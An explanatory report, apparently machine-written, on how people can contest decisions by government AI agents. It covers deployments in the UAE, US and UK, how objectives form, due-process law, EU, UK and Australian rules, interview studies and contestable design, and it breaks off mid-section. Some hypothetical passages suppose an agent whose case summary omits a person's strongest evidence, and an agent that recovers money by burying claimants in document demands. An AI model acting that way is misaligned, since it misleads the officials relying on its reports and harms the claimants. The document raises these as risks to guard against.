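# How the public can contest decisions made by government AI agents

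## What government AI agents decide and what people can contest

A government AI agent is an AI system that a public body uses to make, prepare or carry out decisions about people. It works through a task in several steps, with some autonomy in choosing actions and using tools such as databases or forms. In 2025 and 2026, several governments began planning or testing agents for tax cases, job advice and public services in general.

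People who disagree with a public body can already appeal, complain, sue or campaign. Contestation is a challenge in which affected people or their representatives demand an answer or a change from those responsible. A successful challenge may correct only one decision. If a tenant wins back a stopped payment, for example, the agent still treats everyone else as before. To change how the agent treats everyone, somebody has to change its objective, meaning what it is set to achieve. Leverage is the power of affected people to bring about a lasting change in that objective through their own action.

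Lawyers, designers, campaigners and political theorists disagree about what gives the public power to contest agents' decisions. Some emphasize individual rights of appeal, or agents built so that people can challenge them. Others emphasize public registers of algorithms, citizens' assemblies and councils of affected people, online consultation, lawsuits and campaigns, or elected bodies. Because agents are so new, most of the evidence concerns simpler automated systems, and it does not always apply to agents.

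### Rules, risk scores and agents

In a hypothetical example, a housing-benefit office uses an agent to screen 200,000 claims a year. Managers have told the agent to maximise recovered overpayments, which are sums paid to people who had no right to them. In one year the agent stops 10,000 payments, or 5% of claims. In 4,000 of those cases, or 40%, the tenant had a right to the money.

The office could have used older technology, such as a fixed rule-based program or a risk score. A rule-based program applies conditions that a person has written down, such as "if declared income exceeds the limit, stop the payment." The same facts always give the same result, and a tenant who knows the rule can check it by hand. A risk score is a statistical model's estimate, based on patterns in past cases, of how likely a claim is to contain an overpayment. Somebody must choose the threshold above which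 staff act, and what they do then. A tenant cannot recompute the score, but she can ask which data went into it and where the threshold lies.

An agent starts from a goal and works out the steps. It might compare a tenant's claim with wage records, write to the tenant for a payslip, find the reply insufficient, look up the landlord and then stop the payment. A second tenant with the same income might meet a different sequence of steps. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) similarly distinguishes conventional AI tools, which answer questions or generate content, from agentic systems, which carry out tasks and coordinate several actions on their own. Anyone who wants to challenge the outcome therefore needs more than the rule or the score. She also needs a record of which documents the agent opened, what it passed over, and where it could have acted differently.

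The categories also overlap. An agent can use a risk score as one of its tools, and a public body can give an agent a great deal of freedom or almost none. Readers therefore learn little about who makes the decisions when a government press release calls a system an "agent".

### Three current deployments

The United Arab Emirates has the broadest plan of the three governments. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that agentic AI would transform half of government within two years, and described AI as an executive partner in government operations. On 25 November the cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and a national platform called FedAI, which gives government bodies access to AI models and tools and lets them share what they build. Two days later the government named the first 17 companies and organisations to join the platform. According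 to Gokulan, the strategy also aims to train 80,000 federal employees, cut the time government operations take by at least 50 per cent, and improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent.

The UAE's target does not make clear whether AI agents will make decisions themselves. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (ANI, 2026) gives the target as half of all "operations, services, and tasks", which could include anything from drafting a strategy to refusing a permit. Gokulan described an ambition for AI to play an active part in decision-making, whereas the official Huda Al Hashimi, quoted by ANI, said "Human leads, AI enables". The most likely reading is that agents will decide some matters, prepare others and help people with the rest.

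One part of the plan, a personal assistant named Mira, is clearly for helping people. From March 2027 it is to let citizens, residents and visitors request federal services by talking to their phones in ordinary language. The newspaper Al Bayan reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026) that the cabinet had told every federal body to connect its services to the assistant on a fixed timetable.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, is piloting a much narrower agent. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports remarks by Jim Clifford, who directs return integrity and compliance services in the agency's Taxpayer Service Division. Machine-learning models already search tax returns for anomalies, and the agency groups the flagged returns and compares them with other data to see whether the risk of identity theft or fraud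 is high. The agent would come in after this familiar kind of risk scoring. It would organise the correspondence with the taxpayer, read and summarise the pages the taxpayer sends in, "build a case" and hand it to an employee. Clifford said people would still make the judgments, and he gave no date for full deployment.

This agent prepares a decision for an employee, so its influence depends on what the employee reads. Kerry Thornhill, in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), imagined a taxpayer who responds to an identity check with a letter explaining that she has moved, along with a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The agent's summary records only that she provided address documents. A busy employee reads the summary and keeps the hold in place. A human has made the decision, as promised, but from a file that may be missing the most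 persuasive page. Clifford's reported remarks do not make clear whether staff will see the original pages or whether taxpayers will learn that a tool was involved. Thornhill's case is hypothetical and nobody has shown that the pilot works this way, but the concern applies to any agent that condenses a person's own defence.

The UK government plans to offer optional AI agents that help citizens deal with public services. In August 2025, its *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* described agents that fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments, with a possible national rollout from late 2027. In January 2026, the government chose the AI company Anthropic to help build the first one, an assistant for job seekers on the government website GOV.UK (AI News, 2026). Anthropic described it as an agentic system that gives career advice, helps people find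 training and directs them to suitable services. Anthropic also said users can control what the assistant remembers or opt out altogether. Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* reported that the pilot was expected to start later in 2026.

An agent that helps people but makes no decisions can still harm them in ways that are hard to challenge. For example, if a job seeker never applies for a training grant because the agent didn't mention it, she has no refusal to appeal.

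Not every new British project involves an agent. In *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced tools that will help advisers spot young people who need support, and promised that trained professionals would always make the decisions. As described, these tools are closer to risk scoring than to agents.

### Four things a person can contest

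If an AI agent stops a tenant's housing benefit, she can contest that single decision by arguing that the agent misread a payslip and her income was below the limit. If she wins, her payments resume.

She can also contest the rule or threshold behind the decision. For example, the agent may count any bank transfer above a certain size as income, even a loan from a sister. Changing that rule would help every tenant with a similar transfer, including those who never complained.

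A challenge to the agent's objective goes further, and can make sense even when the agent has made no individual error. The tenant may accept that the office should look for overpayments but object to an agent whose only measure of success is money recovered. She might want it to pay every correct claim on time, or to find people who receive less than they are legally entitled to.

Finally, she can contest the use of an agent at all. The first concern in *AI and the Public Sector*, a policy paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, is who sets and amends the agenda on whether, how and in what domains the state uses AI (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026). People have very unequal power over this. A British job seeker can decline the optional assistant, but the tenant is offered no way to opt out of fraud screening, and an American taxpayer might not know that an agent was used.

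The evidence people need depends on what they are contesting. A payslip can prove that one decision was wrong, but showing that the agent's objective is wrong requires knowing how the agent treats thousands of people and making an argument about what the benefit is for.

### How an objective takes shape

Rarely does one person sit down and write an agent's objective. It comes together in layers, and each layer narrows the one above. In the housing office they might look like this:

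| Layer | Content in the housing example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Tenants below an income limit have a right to benefit; the office must recover overpayments | Parliament |
| Policy | Reduce losses from error and fraud this year | The minister and senior officials |
| Instructions | Maximise recovered overpayments | Managers of the service, often with a supplier |
| Scoring and thresholds | Credit for each pound recovered, no deduction for a wrong stop; a cut-off for action | The technical team or a contractor |

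The statute aims to pay people what they are due and to recover money they were not due, but the policy covers only recovery. The technician who writes the scoring rule works from that policy, so the rule leaves out the tenant's right to benefit. Nobody at any layer decided that 4,000 wrong stops were acceptable, and each person could truthfully say that they had followed the instructions from the layer above.

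A little arithmetic shows how much the bottom layer can hide. Let p be the probability that a claim contains an overpayment, A the amount the office recovers if it does, and H the weight, in money, that the office gives to the harm of stopping a rightful payment. Stopping the claim brings an expected gain of pA and an expected harm of (1 − p)H. It is worth doing when pA is larger than (1 − p)H, which is the same as

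p > H / (A + H).

An instruction to maximise recovered overpayments sets H, and therefore the threshold, at zero. The agent would then stop every claim that raised any doubt, limited only by a shortage of staff or an explicit cut-off. If the office counts a wrong stop as heavily as a successful recovery, so that H equals A, the agent should act only when an overpayment is more likely than not. If a wrong stop counts four times as heavily, the threshold rises to 0.8.

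If we assume for simplicity that A and H are the same for every claim, the agent's 6,000 correct stops and 4,000 wrong ones over the year had a net result of 6,000A − 4,000H. This is negative when H exceeds 1.5A. If a typical recovery is £1,000, anyone who thinks wrongly cutting off a tenant's rent money is worse than losing £1,500 should conclude that the programme does more harm than good. Reasonable people will disagree about that figure, which is a political judgment even though it appears in a settings file as a number between zero and one.

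With a risk score, changing the threshold largely changes the outcome, because the score affects the outcome only through that threshold. But if managers raise an agent's threshold without changing its instruction to recover money, the agent may find other ways to recover it, such as demanding so many documents that tenants give up their claims. People who successfully contest a rule can therefore lose what they gained if the agent's objective stays the same.

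In 2002, well before AI agents, the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that automation had moved discretion from the officials who meet the public to the people who design the systems. Their examples were student grants and traffic fines, which ran on fixed rules. Outside suppliers now also do some of this design work. Mackenzie-Gray Scott put the number of AI contracts in the British public sector at more than 1,500, with a reported value of £3.35 billion. When a contractor writes the scoring rule, even the service's managers may not know what the rule is.

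### Control, accountability and participation

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, has given the most influential defence of contestation. He argues that people are unfree when someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind. On this view, people are free under a government only if they control it, and Pettit described two forms of control. In their authorial role, citizens shape what government does by electing those who write its laws and policies. In their editorial role, they review the results, and can challenge a decision that ignores their interests and have it reconsidered. He thinks elections alone are not enough, because a majority can author policies that dominate a minority. Benefit claimants, for example, may need the power to challenge decisions because they seldom decide elections.

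In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that contestation needs three things: reasons that people can inspect and dispute, a channel through which they can raise the dispute, and a forum that gives it a proper hearing. He did not promise that challengers would win. He also thought that some disputes go better in tribunals and expert bodies, away from party politics. The political theorist Nadia Urbinati has criticised this preference because it takes political judgment away from citizens. Her criticism has some force when the dispute is about an agent's objective, because a tribunal has no special expertise in whether to weigh a tenant's lost rent at one or four times the recovered money.

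The editorial metaphor implies a further limit, since an editor can send back a draft but someone else still writes the next one. If tenants successfully challenge "maximise recovered overpayments" and the housing office replaces it with "minimise losses", they have exercised editorial control but gained almost nothing.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. People often use "accountable" as a compliment, meaning open or responsible, but Bovens deliberately chose a narrower definition that an observer could check. Publishing information does not meet it unless someone can ask questions about the information and the actor may face consequences for a bad answer.

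The Emirati plan illustrates the definition. *Omar Al Olama* (Khalil, 2026) reports the AI minister's account of a "control tower" that records what federal AI agents do and how they reach decisions, and opens the records to continual audit by staff and other AI systems. This could make the agents accountable to the government that runs them. An audit might catch an agent that strays from its goals, but an agent set to maximise recovered overpayments would pass if it did so faithfully. As described, the plan would not make the government accountable to the people the agents deal with, who neither audit the agents nor set their goals.

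*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Sherry Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. Arnstein based its eight rungs on practices she had seen while working on US urban programmes in the 1960s. The bottom two (manipulation and therapy) serve to educate or pacify people. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because citizens may hear and be heard without any assurance that anyone will heed them. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), citizens can bargain with officials or make the decision themselves.

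Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification and that real programmes might need 150 rungs. Later critics have added that people do not always want more control. A tenant with two jobs, for example, may prefer a benefit office that works to a seat on its board. The ladder is still useful for distinguishing how many people take part from how much power they have. If a government consults thousands of people about an agent and publishes a summary but keeps the whole decision for itself, Arnstein's scheme puts that on the fourth rung.

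### Four tests of leverage

From these three accounts one can derive four tests for any procedure that claims to give people leverage over an agent.

Pettit's channel is of little use if only officials can open it, and on the lower rungs of Arnstein's ladder the authority chooses when to listen and about what. The usual answer to who can start a challenge is "the person affected", which is too narrow for challenges to objectives. Each of the 4,000 wronged tenants sees one stopped payment. A tenants' union might see the pattern and complain about it, if the procedure allows. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argued that individual members of the public should not have to recognise and challenge harmful systems, which is a reason to ask whether an organisation or a regulator can also start a challenge.

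Challengers need information, which is Pettit's basis for contestation and the first stage of Bovens's accountability relationship. A tenant needs her own file, including the pages that a summary left out. Someone challenging the objective needs the instruction, the scoring rule and the rate of wrong stops. Sometimes the information does not exist. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS uses AI for hundreds of purposes and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

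A duty to respond, meaning a legal or formal obligation to answer publicly and with reasons, helps only when it binds someone with the authority to change what is being contested. A caseworker can restore a payment but cannot rewrite the agent's instructions, and a contractor can adjust a threshold but cannot change the policy behind it.

Bovens required only that an actor who gives an inadequate answer may face consequences, which range from an embarrassing headline to an order suspending the agent. Arnstein would ask whether the challengers have any power over that outcome or must rely on the authority's good will. Because leverage means a lasting change, someone must also be able to check a year later that the old objective has not returned under a new name.

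A procedure can do well on these tests at one layer and badly at the next. Suppose the tenant has an ordinary right of appeal to an independent tribunal. She can start the case herself, see her file and get an answer from the office, and if the answer is poor, the tribunal can order the office to pay. That is a strong procedure for contesting the decision about her own benefit. But the tribunal may have no power to hear a complaint about the instruction to maximise recovered overpayments, and the office may have no duty to show her that instruction.

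## The case for individual rights to notice, reasons and appeal

When a housing office stops a tenant's benefit, the law usually requires it to tell her about the decision (notice), explain it (reasons), and allow a review if she objects (appeal). Lawyers developed these protections with human officials in mind. Supporters of such rights want to extend them to automated decisions and restore them where automation has weakened them.

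### Dignity, errors and majorities

Part of the argument is about respect. An office that cuts off someone's rent money without explaining why or listening to her treats her badly, even if it calculated the amount correctly. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), a chapter on automated adjudication, argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if a utilitarian calculation projects that they would be better off. On this view, a housing office should not offer tenants faster payments in return for giving up their right to a hearing.

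Appeals also produce information that an office has little reason to look for. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron gave the example of the US "No Fly" list. If a terrorist manages to board a plane, officials may well study the algorithm and fix it. If the algorithm flags a four-year-old child, they probably won't ask whether it flags too many people. Similarly, the housing office's auditors will look for overpayments that the agent missed, but a wrongly stopped payment looks like a saving until the tenant complains. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* adds that a challenge to one decision can uncover a systemic error and save money in the long run, although offices may not act on what they learn.

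A right also works for someone who has no allies. A tenant with a right of appeal and a good case can win without recruiting members for a campaign or finding votes for a new law. This matters most to small or unpopular groups. Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that privatization, prediction and automation together put minorities at risk, and she looks to the courts to improve oversight by applying the principles of due process and equal protection.

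American proposals for regulating AI have mostly relied on system-wide measures such as impact assessments and audits. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argued for an individual right to contest decisions as well, modelled on due process. They sorted possible designs into four archetypes along two dimensions. The first is whether the procedure is a precise rule ("the office must answer within 14 days") or a loose standard ("the office must give a fair opportunity to object"). The second is whether the law covers only procedure or also adds a substantive right, such as a right not to have a family loan counted as income. Without that right, a tenant could get a prompt and courteous hearing and still lose because the office counted the loan.

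### What automation does to a hearing

Citron wrote about the benefit systems of the 2000s, which applied fixed rules in software. In Colorado, the CBMS system handled food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It prompted caseworkers to record whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", which no federal or state policy required. Citron also reported a programming error that imposed unlawful income and asset limits on breast cancer patients.

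She found that such systems damaged hearings at two points. Some stopped benefits without warning, and others sent notices with little explanation. The Colorado and Texas systems kept no audit trail, meaning a record of the facts and rules behind each step, so claimants often could not find out what they had to disprove. At the hearing itself, the officer might have automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even against contrary evidence. American law disqualifies hearing officers who have a financial stake or a personal connection to the parties, but not those who assume that the computer is right.

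Citron's remedies included warning hearing officers about automation bias and requiring them to state which computer-generated facts or legal findings they relied on. The second requirement would be useful with an agent. If a file records that a tenant "supplied no adequate proof of income", an officer who has to name the findings behind her decision may notice that the agent, not a human, judged the proof inadequate. Ryan Calo and Citron later called the situation a crisis of legitimacy in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021).

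### Weighing the cost of a hearing

American courts use a test from the case of George Eldridge to decide how much procedure the government owes someone before it takes a benefit away. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. It let him reply in writing but gave him no hearing before the payments stopped. Eldridge sued, relying on *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare.

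Eldridge lost in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), where Justice Lewis Powell told courts to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. If the housing-benefit office were an American agency and a tenant demanded a hearing before its agent stopped her payments, a court would weigh these same factors.

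**The private interest.** Powell reasoned that disability benefit does not depend on financial need, so a worker who loses it may have savings, family earnings or other public support, while the welfare recipients in *Goldberg* might have had nothing to live on while they waited. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called this speculative, noting that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and had to sleep in one bed. The tenant has a stronger claim than Eldridge, because she qualifies for housing benefit only if her income is low, and back pay a year later will not undo an eviction.

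**The risk of error and the value of safeguards.** Powell thought that disability decisions usually depend on medical reports, which doctors can communicate well in writing, while welfare decisions more often depend on whether an official believes the claimant. Eldridge's supporters pointed to reversal rates on appeal, which ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on how they were calculated. Powell gave these figures limited weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence as their appeals proceeded.

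In the housing example, 40% of the agent's stops are wrong. That is a true error rate, so Powell's objection to reversal rates doesn't apply. A hearing might also help a lot, since whether a transfer from the tenant's sister was a loan may depend on whether someone believes the tenant. But it will help less if the agent identified the transfer correctly and applied a rule that counts every transfer as income, because then the tenant needs to challenge the rule.

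In weighing the government's interest, Powell counted both the cost of the hearings and the benefits that ineligible people would receive while they waited. He warned that deserving claimants might end up bearing these costs. Suppose a short hearing costs the housing office £100 and delays each stop by a month, during which the tenant receives £600. Hearings for all 10,000 cases cost £1 million. The office also pays £3.6 million to the 6,000 tenants with no right to the money, if it recovers none of it. If the hearings prevent 3,000 of the 4,000 wrong stops, the office spends about £1,530 for each one prevented.

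Courts don't calculate this precisely, and people can disagree about whether £1,530 is a lot to pay to keep a family's rent money coming. But the tenant would have a good chance of getting a hearing, because her situation looks much more like *Goldberg* than *Mathews*.

She would find it much harder to get an expert to examine the agent. Citron predicted that courts would refuse such requests because the expert would cost too much compared with the benefit to one person. Citron thought this comparison was mistaken. A court that looks at a single case weighs the cost of the examination against the value of correcting one decision, when it should multiply that value by the number of future decisions the correction reaches. If an examination costs £200,000 and leads the office to fix an error behind 1,000 wrong stops a year, it costs £200 per wrong stop prevented in the first year and less after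 that. Extra hearings are different because the office has to pay for each one.

Citron's argument works best for the fixed rules she was writing about, because programmers can correct a rule once and the correction applies to every later case at almost no extra cost. With an agent, they can rewrite an instruction, but they must then test whether the agent follows it across many different cases, and may have to test it again whenever the supplier changes the underlying model. F is therefore larger and n less certain, though the calculation could still easily favour the tenant when the agent handles 200,000 claims a year.

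### Rights in the EU, the UK and Australia

In the United States, as Lawfare notes, the federal laws behind many programmes already require notice and a chance to be heard, whether or not the agency uses AI. Elsewhere, governments have written rules specifically for automated decisions.

| Rules | What triggers them | What the public body must or should disclose | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 and related articles | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | That it automated the decision, meaningful information about the logic, and the likely consequences | Usually a person at the same body, then a data protection authority or court |
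| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, which the person thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Nobody under Article 86 itself; she must use other appeals or complain to a regulator |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | A person at the same body, then the data protection regulator or a court |
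| Australia: government guidance | An AI system "materially influenced" an action with legal or significant effects | That AI influenced the action, and how to challenge it | A tribunal or court, under existing review rights |

Article 22 gives people a right not to face a solely automated decision, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Public bodies will mostly rely on the last exception. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but the article's minimum list (human intervention, a chance to give one's view, and a right to contest the decision) expressly covers only contract and consent. A benefit claimant may therefore have to look in national law to find out what she can demand.

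The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights broadly. In December 2023 it ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman who had been denied a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA refused to give the details, arguing that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the lender would owe the applicant an explanation, and it might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

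A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit check had led to a customer being refused a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month. The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

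It is unclear whether a tenant could use the AI Act's right to an explanation before December 2027. Article 86, which sets out the right, formally applies from 2 August 2026. However, EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main rules for a class of high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, until 2 December 2027. The postponement does not mention Article 86, but it covers the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and Article 86 depends on those rules.

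British law became more permissive in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions as long as they tell the person, let her respond, bring in a human if she asks and let her contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. People also keep the ordinary right to appeal a benefit decision to an independent tribunal.

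The Australian Government's *Contestability* guidance advises agencies to notify people clearly and concisely, before an action or when it happens. It also tells agencies to ensure that a staff member can answer questions from a court or tribunal about what the AI system did. A tribunal can usually decide the case afresh (merits review), while a court checks whether the decision was lawful (judicial review). The guidance supplements existing law and creates no new right, but the Attorney-General's Department is working on a common legal framework for automated decisions, following the Royal Commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, but this requirement does not include notifying the person affected.

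### When an official signs the agent's file

Governments often promise that a human will make the final decision, as the US tax agency has done for its pilot. Suppose the housing office makes the same promise. Its agent builds the file and recommends stopping the payment, and an official reads the summary and signs.

The office would argue that Article 22 does not apply because a person made the decision. European data protection authorities have long held that a token signature isn't enough. The official must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must consider the relevant data. The tenant could also cite the SCHUFA ruling and argue that an official who almost always follows the agent's file draws strongly on it. She might still lose, because SCHUFA sent a number to a separate company and the Court was worried about a gap in legal protection between the two, whereas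 the housing office runs both steps itself. A written summary also gives an official more to consider than a probability does.

Whether Article 22 applies would depend largely on how the office works. If one official signs all 10,000 stops at 50 a day, she will need 200 working days. In a seven-hour day she has about eight minutes per file, which is enough to read a summary but rarely enough to check it against months of bank statements. How often she rejects the agent's recommendation also matters. Since 40% of the stops she signs are wrong, she is missing many errors. The tenant sees only her own case, but to prove that Article 22 applies, she needs figures on workload and rejections that only the office has.

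The British test raises much the same dispute over what makes human involvement "meaningful". Under the Act, decision-makers must consider how far they relied on profiling, and ministers may specify what counts as meaningful involvement.

Article 86 avoids the problem because it requires only that the office based its decision on the system's output. But the AI Act has a different loophole, which lets a system on the high-risk list escape that label if it only performs a preparatory task and poses no significant risk. An office could describe building a file as preparation. Systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption, though, and an agent that examines a tenant's finances and conduct for signs of fraud is very probably profiling her.

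Of the four texts, only the Australian one clearly covers this agent, and it is the only one that isn't law. The Australian Government considers an AI system likely to influence an action if it recommends a decision to a human or supplies substantive analysis, and this agent does both.

### What people need in order to appeal

Two interview studies looked at what happens, or might happen, once people have a right to object. Neither involved an AI agent or any algorithm in actual use.

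*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024) had 44 participants in the Boston area and near Chennai, India, some of whom spoke in groups. They included applicants for housing assistance or land deeds; the case managers, charity workers and lawyers who helped them; and the officials who handled applications. Human officials made the decisions in the processes studied.

The researchers concluded that clear information was necessary but not sufficient. One woman near Boston won her appeal after the housing authority denied her priority status, but she still could not say why it had turned her down. Her case manager had understood the denial and guided her through the appeal. The woman said she wouldn't appeal again because, as an immigrant from El Salvador, she felt grateful to be in the country and did not want to bother anybody.

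Others had trouble much earlier. Boston applicants generally had ten days to answer the housing authority, even if they had been on a waiting list for years and had since moved. One had followed up regularly for about a decade before she discovered that she was no longer on the list, and staff told her to reapply. Near Chennai, officials sometimes denied receiving an application, so charity workers kept dated copies and asked officials to sign them at every follow-up meeting.

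Lawyers and case managers also knew which arguments would work. A tenant facing the loss of her housing might tell the hearing officer that she was sorry and it wouldn't happen again. A lawyer would explain that she was in treatment for anxiety and depression and that her doctor would review her medication. That would give the authority a reason to let her stay. The tenant would not have learned to make this argument from even an accurate explanation of the original decision.

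For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. The researchers showed each person a fictional letter from their city that accused them of renting illegally and warned of a penalty of up to €21,750. The letter said that AI had helped to detect the case and gave them six weeks to object by phone. Amsterdam had designed a real system of this kind but had not deployed it by January 2024.

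Participants then saw an information sheet listing the features that had raised their risk score, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for an anonymous report. They all most wanted to know why the system had flagged them, which the list did not explain. One participant wanted to know what they had done wrong and complained about getting numbers instead of "concrete reasoning". Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision. The scores might explain how the software reached its result, but people needed to know what the city was accusing them of and which evidence could clear them.

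They generally preferred a human reviewer, who could deal with unusual situations and change the outcome. Many asked for an independent third party with both legal and technical knowledge. Most cared first about clearing their own name, and some questioned the algorithm itself only when they imagined that they had never rented out the property. They thought it would be more realistic to challenge the system as a group.

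These participants were reacting to an imaginary letter, and nine of the 21 had backgrounds in computer science or engineering. If they wanted expert help to deal with a risk score, a tenant about to lose her rent money will probably need it at least as much.

### Advocates and simpler procedures

Critics object that individual rights mostly help people with time, confidence and a lawyer. The interviews support this objection, and so does arithmetic. Suppose one in ten of the 4,000 wronged tenants appeals, and three quarters of those win. Then 300 people get their benefit back and 3,700 do not. If every wronged tenant who appealed won, another 100 would get their benefit back, whereas if half of the wronged tenants appealed, at the original success rate, another 1,200 would. An office with excellent appeal hearings could therefore still leave most of its mistakes uncorrected.

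Supporters of these rights can reply that this is a reason to fund advocates. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* describes case managers and lawyers who helped people who would otherwise have missed a deadline, framed their case badly or never appealed, but these helpers were in short supply. A housing official near Boston said most local legal services focused on keeping people in their homes, and fewer helped those whose applications had failed.

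Paying for advocates need not take an enormous sum. If the housing office recovers £1,000 from each of its 6,000 correct stops, it brings in £6 million a year. Five per cent of that would pay for six advocates at £50,000 each. If half of the wronged tenants came to them, each advocate would have about 330 cases a year, plus those of tenants who turn out to have no good claim. The advocates could manage such a heavy load only if most cases were simple.

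Simpler procedures would therefore be needed too. The same study suggests letting applicants name a case manager as a contact, asking people whether they want an advocate to contact them, and publicising when officials can extend a deadline. An office could also keep paying until it has heard an appeal, as *Goldberg* required for welfare. These measures would bring in more appeals, and Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have already drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

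Some mistakes can be corrected before anyone has to appeal. One person Yurrita and colleagues interviewed proposed that, before issuing a warning, the city contact anyone the system flags, explain why it flagged them, and discuss whether the system has made a mistake. If the housing office did this, the tenant could explain her sister's loan over the phone while her rent was still being paid.

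## The case for building agents so that they can be challenged

A tenant can have a good right of appeal and still lose because nobody can reconstruct how the housing office handled her claim. If the office never recorded which bank statement its agent read, a hearing officer can't find out later. Some designers, lawyers and computer scientists therefore argue that a right of appeal is useless unless engineers and managers prepare for challenges while building the system. They call this goal contestability, the property of a system or procedure that makes a challenge possible and effective.

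### Preparing for disputes

The legal scholar Marco Almada argued for "contestability by design" in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019). *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) recounts that he wanted systems to let users and third parties seek human intervention in a decision, which requires both information and a working channel for requests. He also wanted people to be able to dispute a system's assumptions before it made any decisions. For example, tenants could object to treating large bank transfers as a sign of fraud while the system was still being planned.

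Kars Alfrink, a design researcher at Delft University of Technology, and three colleagues brought both stages together in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022). Their framework lists five features a system should have: safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let affected people or outsiders scrutinise the system. It also lists six practices for the organisation: safeguards before launch, development methods that invite disagreement, quality checks during development, more checks after launch, plans for reducing risk, and outside oversight. They derived the framework from a review of mostly theoretical literature and had not yet tested it on a working system.

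In January 2024 a workshop called "Challenging the Machine" brought together American officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates. According to Lawfare, one participant with severe physical disabilities described how hard it was to challenge decisions about her care after Idaho's Medicaid agency automated its assessment of people's needs. The organisers then published 17 recommendations in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024). The recommendations call for agencies to notify the public before deciding to automate, so that people can challenge the whole system before it harms many of them. They also say that if a system's decisions could hurt someone, its designers must choose a technique that the person or their representative can understand. The document warns that some techniques may be incompatible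 with contestability and says agencies should not use them, but it gives no examples.

Agencies should also test the appeal features on realistic cases before launch and remain able to abandon a system that turns out not to be contestable enough. They should treat a high rate of challenges as a possible sign of a flaw. Contractors should not be able to block a challenge by claiming trade secrets. The software's criteria must never replace the legal ones. If the legal test is whether a treatment is medically necessary, for example, a patient must be able to rely on facts that the software did not use.

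The organisers wanted to work out how to put an executive order on AI by President Biden into practice. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the recommendations are still only advice.

### Obstacles in Amsterdam

Amsterdam already has a modest example of contestable design. Camera cars scan number plates to find drivers who haven't paid for parking, and a driver who gets a fine has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photographs. In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) imagined a more ambitious version and asked 17 of the city's civil servants what obstacles it would face.

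The researchers made a two-minute film about camera cars that look for rubbish in the streets. In the film, some residents feel watched, the system mistakes people's belongings for rubbish, and its model goes out of date, so real rubbish piles up. Residents ask for an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and get a decision. The city then makes changes, such as having a person check the images before anyone acts on them.

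The researchers identified 13 challenges from the interviews. Some concerned what residents can know. For example, a person may not realise that an algorithm played any part in her case. Even insiders got confused. One interviewee recalled colleagues describing a score of 0.8 as 80% accuracy, when it measured how well the model's outlines overlapped with real objects.

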